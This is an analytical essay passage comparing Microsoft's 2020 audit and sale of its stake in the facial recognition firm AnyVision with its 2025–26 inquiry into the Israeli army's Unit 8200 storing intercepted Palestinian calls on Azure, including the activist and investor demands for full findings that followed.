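A shareholder with a few percent of a private company can vote its shares, but the other owners can outvote it. It gets some financial information and may have a board seat if it negotiated for one. It does not normally see customer contracts, and it cannot tell engineers to cancel an installation.

Microsoft had negotiated more than this, including the pledge and the right to an audit. But an investor can only learn from an audit what has already happened. If Covington had found a breach, Microsoft could have complained, perhaps sued, or sold its shares. Selling would not have removed the software from any cameras, and it would have ended whatever influence Microsoft had.

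A supplier has more direct power. The customer has to accept its terms of service, and if the software runs on the supplier's own computers, as with cloud services, the supplier can measure how much the customer uses and switch off the service. Microsoft said it would now focus on commercial relationships of this kind, which gave it "greater oversight and control". The advantage is much smaller when customers run the software themselves. In a statement about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

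When it announced the sale, Microsoft also said it would stop making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, worldwide. As worded, the policy still allowed Microsoft to buy such a company outright or sell it cloud services. It also did not apply to Microsoft's own facial recognition business. iTnews reported that Microsoft was still developing the technology for commercial and public sector customers, although it had turned down some sales on human rights grounds, including one to the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House rated not free.

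A spokesman could not say when Microsoft would sell its AnyVision shares or who would buy them, and the joint statement did not include a price. It was unclear whether the policy affected any of M12's other investments.

Microsoft's explanation doesn't fully account for the sale, because it already knew it was a minority investor when it invested in June 2019. It may have learned since then how expensive oversight would be. A team of former prosecutors had spent months on one question about one customer, and legal restrictions had still prevented them from seeing some information. Microsoft could hardly repeat such an investigation every time a newspaper made an allegation.

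### The #DropAnyVision campaign

Campaigners instead credited the sale to their own pressure. Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group that supports Palestinian rights, had run the #DropAnyVision campaign with MPower Change and SumOfUs. In the group's press release the day after the announcement, *Microsoft drops AnyVision* (2020), the coalition said it had collected over 75,000 petition signatures, "forcing Microsoft to launch an external audit". In late January 2020 activists had taken the petition to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, where some Microsoft employees joined them. One employee, the software engineer Ranjan Pradeep, said he was "horrified" that Microsoft was funding AnyVision. Shareholders had also asked about the investment at Microsoft's annual meeting on 4 December 2019.

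The claim that the petition led to the audit is doubtful, and NBC's investigation seems the more likely cause. Microsoft told Solon in late October 2019 that it was going ahead with an audit, three months before the activists delivered the petition. The coalition did not say how many people had signed by October, and it acknowledged that NBC's investigation also came before the announcement of Holder's audit.

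There is a stronger case that the campaign influenced the sale. By March 2020 Microsoft had faced questions from employees, shareholders and petitioners, and the audit was unlikely to satisfy people who objected to the checkpoint system as well as the alleged programme. Keeping the shares would have meant facing more questions. The investors' influence is harder to judge because the coalition did not say who asked the questions in December, how many shares they held or what Microsoft answered.

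No public evidence shows which reason mattered more. Both accounts come from press statements, and each side had an interest in its own version. Microsoft would not have wanted to appear to give in to a boycott campaign, and the campaigners wanted a victory.

The breadth of the new policy is some evidence for Microsoft's account, because Microsoft could have met the campaign's demand by selling only its AnyVision stake. But a general policy also let Microsoft sell its stake without accusing AnyVision of anything, and made another campaign like this one less likely. It would help to know when Microsoft decided to sell, because if it decided before Covington reported, the lessons of the audit can't have been the whole reason.

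The two explanations also fit together well, because poor oversight of a company is mostly a theoretical worry for an investor until outsiders complain about what the company does.

### Unit 8200 and the second inquiry

In 2025 Microsoft faced a similar accusation, this time as a supplier, the role it had said it preferred. Israel's Defence Ministry was a customer bound by Microsoft's terms of service, and some of the ministry's data was stored in Microsoft's own data centres.

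On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which summarizes that reporting, the system had been in use since 2022 and took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the army had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit intended to store.

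Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli military work once that year. In May it said that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. It based this on an internal review and on fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name, which together included interviews with dozens of employees. On 15 August it said that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations", and that Covington would review them with help from a technical consultancy. It promised to publish the factual findings.

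The first results came on 25 September, when Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain services to a unit of the ministry. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. They called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

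Microsoft had more control as a supplier than it had as a small shareholder in AnyVision, and fifty days after the Guardian's article it had switched off some of the army's services. This probably had less effect than it seems, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The army also kept its other Microsoft services.

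The case counts more heavily against the other half of Microsoft's reasoning in 2020, that commercial relationships bring better oversight. Microsoft had stored the data for years, and its own review had missed the problem. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments are reasonable, since few businesses or governments would use a cloud provider that read their files. But they mean that even a supplier with detailed billing records may know very little about what a customer is doing.

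### The final summary and the security clearances

Microsoft last described the inquiry in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The document has no date, but Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026) covered it on 5 June 2026, and investors critical of Microsoft also date it to June. It therefore came out in the first days of that month, more than eight months after Smith's message. Microsoft wrote that Covington had continued working after September and that its "factual findings remain the same".

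Most of the new material is about procedure. Microsoft said it would:

- check national security contracts more carefully before signing them
- review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- review its policies on acceptable use periodically, as circumstances change
- give employees more guidance on those policies
- add ways for employees to report concerns, including anonymously

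The review of clearances is the most relevant to AnyVision, because an employee with a security clearance may be legally unable to tell a manager abroad what a military customer is doing. Microsoft did not describe the problem this way or name Israel. It said only that employees needed to understand how to "navigate security clearance requirements". Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* says that people familiar with the investigation told reporters it had examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between Microsoft and the army. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there.

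According to The Decoder, Globes reported that Microsoft had also looked into whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after that investigation, as did several other managers. Microsoft mentioned none of this in the summary.

If Microsoft struggled to learn from its own employees what an Israeli military customer was doing, it would have had much more trouble getting this information from the employees of a company in which it held a small stake. On this point, the 2025 case supports what Microsoft said when it sold its AnyVision shares.

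### The two inquiries compared

| | AnyVision, 2019–20 | Azure, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's position | Minority investor | Supplier |
| Evidence examined | AnyVision's staff, records, products and premises, and unnamed third parties | Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Off limits | Some sensitive information, under legal restrictions | All content the ministry stored on Azure |
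| Finding | No mass surveillance programme powered by AnyVision; no proven breach | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |
| Published | A short summary, on the day Microsoft announced the sale | A message to staff, then a summary in June 2026 |
| Consequence | Sale of the stake and a new investment policy | Some services disabled and five changes to procedure |

Covington could not see what may have been the best evidence in either inquiry, but this weakened the AnyVision audit more. To rule out the alleged programme, the lawyers had to be confident about material they could not see. In 2025 they could support the Guardian's report by finding enough traces in Microsoft's accounts and emails, without listening to any calls. The missing evidence in 2025 matters more for the question of how the army used the recordings, including whether they helped it choose targets, because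 business records were unlikely to show this.

Covington also had better leads in 2025. The Guardian had obtained leaked internal Microsoft documents, and the lawyers could look for related records in their own client's files. Microsoft's May review, which Covington did not conduct, lacked those leads. It was mainly about harm to people in Gaza, but Microsoft had also used it to say that it knew of no breach of its terms of service. The review shows how easily a company can find "no evidence" of something that a better-informed search turns up a few months later.

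The 2025 result is only mildly reassuring about Covington's independence. The firm reported something its client would rather not have heard, but the leaked documents would have made a clean result very hard to defend.

Microsoft did not publish Covington's full findings from the 2025 inquiry either. In 2020 journalists could at least quote sentences they attributed to Covington, but the 2026 summary is Microsoft's own description of what Covington found. Microsoft does not specify which "elements" of the Guardian's report the evidence supported.

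### Demands for the full findings

Human rights groups welcomed Microsoft's September 2025 decision and urged it to go further. Amnesty International (2025) called on the company to investigate all its contracts with Israel. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch called the decision "an important first step" in *Israel/Palestine* (2025), and the group and its partners urged Microsoft to suspend any service that contributed to abuses.

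By May 2026, five groups were complaining that Microsoft had still published nothing more, even though Covington had finished its review. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* asked which military bodies and services the review had covered, which services Microsoft had suspended, and how it would compensate Palestinians. In a separate article, one of the five, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that Microsoft had shown more accountability than Google or Amazon, but it also wanted to know exactly what Microsoft had switched off.

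The June summary did not answer these questions. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argued that it fell short of Microsoft's promise to share the factual findings. The investors' complaint that Microsoft did not explain its methods is slightly overstated, since Microsoft did say that Covington had used business records and no customer content. They were right that Microsoft gave few specific findings and offered no remedy to the people whose calls the army had recorded.

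Investors had also filed a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks work. It failed in December 2025 with over 26 percent of the vote. Shareholders with more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before, refiled it for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026.

The day before that meeting, a coalition of legal groups repeated the demand for a full report, in a letter announced in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, two campaign groups complained to the Dutch privacy regulator about a different Azure case, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). One was Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, which had helped run #DropAnyVision.

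Their complaint concerns Al-Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli travel permits, including those needed at the crossings where AnyVision's software matched faces. Permit holders must send a selfie with their phone's location switched on to prove they have returned to the West Bank, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. The groups relied on material from a whistleblower at Microsoft. Amnesty International examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Unlike Covington, the Dutch regulator has legal powers to demand information from Microsoft.
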